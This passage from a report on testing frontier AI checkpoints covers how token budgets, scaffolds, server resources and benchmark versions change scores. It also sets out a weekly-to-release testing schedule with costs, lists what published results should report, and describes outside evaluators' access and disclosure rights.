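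For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased AISI's estimate of the 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. That is 2.8 doublings, more than the buffer of 1.85 doublings in the first calculation. A developer that sets its threshold for attackers with large token budgets but tests with a small one could have no buffer left.

The larger budget also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. If the 4.7-month doubling time shortened in proportion, it would be 2.9 months, and the developer would have to act at 3.1 hours instead of 4.4.

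Testers can run each checkpoint at a low, fixed budget and at a high one. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve of performance against tokens used. They call a curve flat if a tenfold increase in the budget would add less than one percentage point at the rate seen over the last doubling.

By that definition, the newer Mythos checkpoint levelled off on The Last Ones before 100 million tokens, after completing most but not all of the steps on average. A larger token budget would probably have added little in that setup, though the curve is based on only five attempts.

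A larger budget helps more on some tests than on others. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models about ten times the usual budget on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the average score rose by 11.7 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test that already allows long attempts, nearly doubling the limit added 0.3 points. The rules for submitting answers also affected scores. On the academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam, scores doubled when models could keep trying and were told whether each answer was right.

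### Other changes that affect the score

The scaffold can have an even larger effect than the token budget. Bjarnason and colleagues tested Devstral-2, a coding model from the French company Mistral, with two scaffolds. It solved 63.5% of the tasks with nano-agent, their own simple scaffold, and 34.9% with R2E-Gym. A tester who switched scaffolds between checkpoints could therefore see the score rise or fall by almost 29 points even if the model had not changed.

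The scaffold also affects which model looks better. DeepSWE-preview was trained with the R2E-Gym scaffold and scored 34.4% with it, almost the same as Devstral-2. With nano-agent, it scored 31.4%, less than half of Devstral-2's score. Public leaderboards such as Epoch AI's page for the coding test Terminal-Bench therefore list combinations of model and scaffold.

The computers that run the tasks can also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that removing the limits on memory and other resources raised a Claude model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by six percentage points, with the same scaffold and tasks. Generous limits prevented some crashes and also let the model use methods that needed a lot of memory. On one statistical modelling task, some models began by installing large software packages and ran out of memory, while others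 wrote the mathematics themselves and needed much less.

Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard differences under three points unless the testers used matching setups. It has also noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, though it has not measured this, so it suggests running tests at several times on several days.

The tasks can change too. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found faults in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, such as unclear instructions and graders that didn't check answers properly. The paper's corrected version, 2.1, raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points. The ranking hardly changed, so the old version was still useful for comparing agents tested on it. But if an old checkpoint is tested on 2.0 and a new one on 2.1, the repairs could look like a jump in ability.

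The most reliable way to compare two checkpoints is to run them at the same time, with the same tasks, scaffold, budget and servers, alternating between them so that a temporary slowdown affects both. If any of these conditions has to change, the tester should first run the old checkpoint under the new conditions, much as METR did with 14 earlier models in January.

### A schedule for testing

A practical schedule has a quick test for regular checkpoints, a full evaluation when something important changes, and a retest of the version the developer releases. The costs below assume AISI's average of about $10 per attempt on its narrow tasks with a 50-million-token limit, and $80 per attempt on a cyber range. They include running the model but exclude staff and building tasks.

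| Test | When to run it | Attempts | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick set | weekly, and before staff get a new checkpoint | 100 on narrow tasks | $1,000 |
| Full set | when the quick score rises, a trigger is met, or three months have passed | 1,000 on narrow tasks and 42 on a range | $13,000 |
| Release retest | before outsiders get access | 1,000 on narrow tasks and 84 on a range, half with the last fully tested checkpoint | $17,000 |

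The quick set could consist of 20 tasks with five attempts each. The tasks should be ones the model solves only some of the time, and the developer should keep them out of training. With 100 attempts per checkpoint, the test would detect a rise in the success rate from 40% to 60% about 80% of the time. Six months of weekly tests would cost about $26,000.

Evaluators should compare each result with that of the last fully tested checkpoint, not just the previous week's. A model that gains four points a week will have gained 20 after five weeks, but no single weekly change will stand out. Running the reference checkpoint again whenever conditions change would add about $1,000 to the cost.

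An outside team could supply the tasks for the quick set and inspect the results, or run the tests itself on the developer's systems. Before a full test, METR uses a small development set to choose a scaffold and fix faults. A developer could run a similar set much more often.

For the full set, METR's process takes one to two weeks, even though its roughly 1,000 attempts should take only about a day. Systems break and tasks need fixing, so METR often has to restart some attempts. Much of the time therefore goes on work that more computing power won't eliminate.

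A developer can run a new test after a set amount of added compute, after a set time, or at the end of a training stage. The three-month limit is the longest gap allowed between tests, and the developer should shorten it if a jump in capability would use up its safety margin. Outside testers also need working access from the start, including to a version of the model without safeguards.

The release retest should use the exact weights that customers or partners will receive. Testers need those weights both with and without the final safeguards. Running both the new checkpoint and the last fully tested one on a cyber range shows whether training has made an important difference since then. If it has, the developer also needs to reconsider any slower tests, such as expert red-teaming, done on the earlier checkpoint.

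Parts of this schedule are already in use. AISI makes up to ten attempts per cyber range and now tests leading models at several token budgets. It is also trying to find the smallest budget that gives an informative result, and to forecast the results of expensive tests from cheaper ones. If those forecasts prove reliable, testers could check many more checkpoints. Until then, a quick test can't replace the full set, because it can miss abilities that appear only after tens of millions of tokens.

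Irregular's cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, can help set a token budget. It is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as successes become more common, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. It also shows how a difference between checkpoints changes what an attacker would pay. At $80 per attempt, a completed attack costs about $267 with an earlier checkpoint that succeeds 30% of the time and $133 with a later one that succeeds 60% of the time, so the later checkpoint halves a cost that was already low.

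### What to publish with a result

Published results often leave out the information needed to repeat them. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, mostly developers' reports, papers and leaderboards, and found that 69% gave no token limit and 56% did not give the number of attempts per task. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or a test that allowed more tokens or attempts.

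A useful record would identify the exact checkpoint, for example with a hash, and give the dates when the developer saved it and the tester ran it. It would also state the token limit, scaffold, task version, server resources, safeguards and number of attempts. For a cyber range, the tester should publish how far each attempt got, not just the average. None of this requires publishing the tasks or explaining how to carry out an attack.

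Outside evaluators are gaining more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Evaluators with employee-like access could see when the company saves a much stronger checkpoint instead of waiting to receive one.

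Evaluators may still be unable to publish what they find. Anthropic removed information from METR's October assessment, for example, but METR had the right to disclose the removal and say whether its findings depended on the removed information. The same arrangement could cover checkpoint tests. An evaluator could state how many checkpoints it had tested, when, and whether any had reached the action level, even if the developer kept the scores secret.
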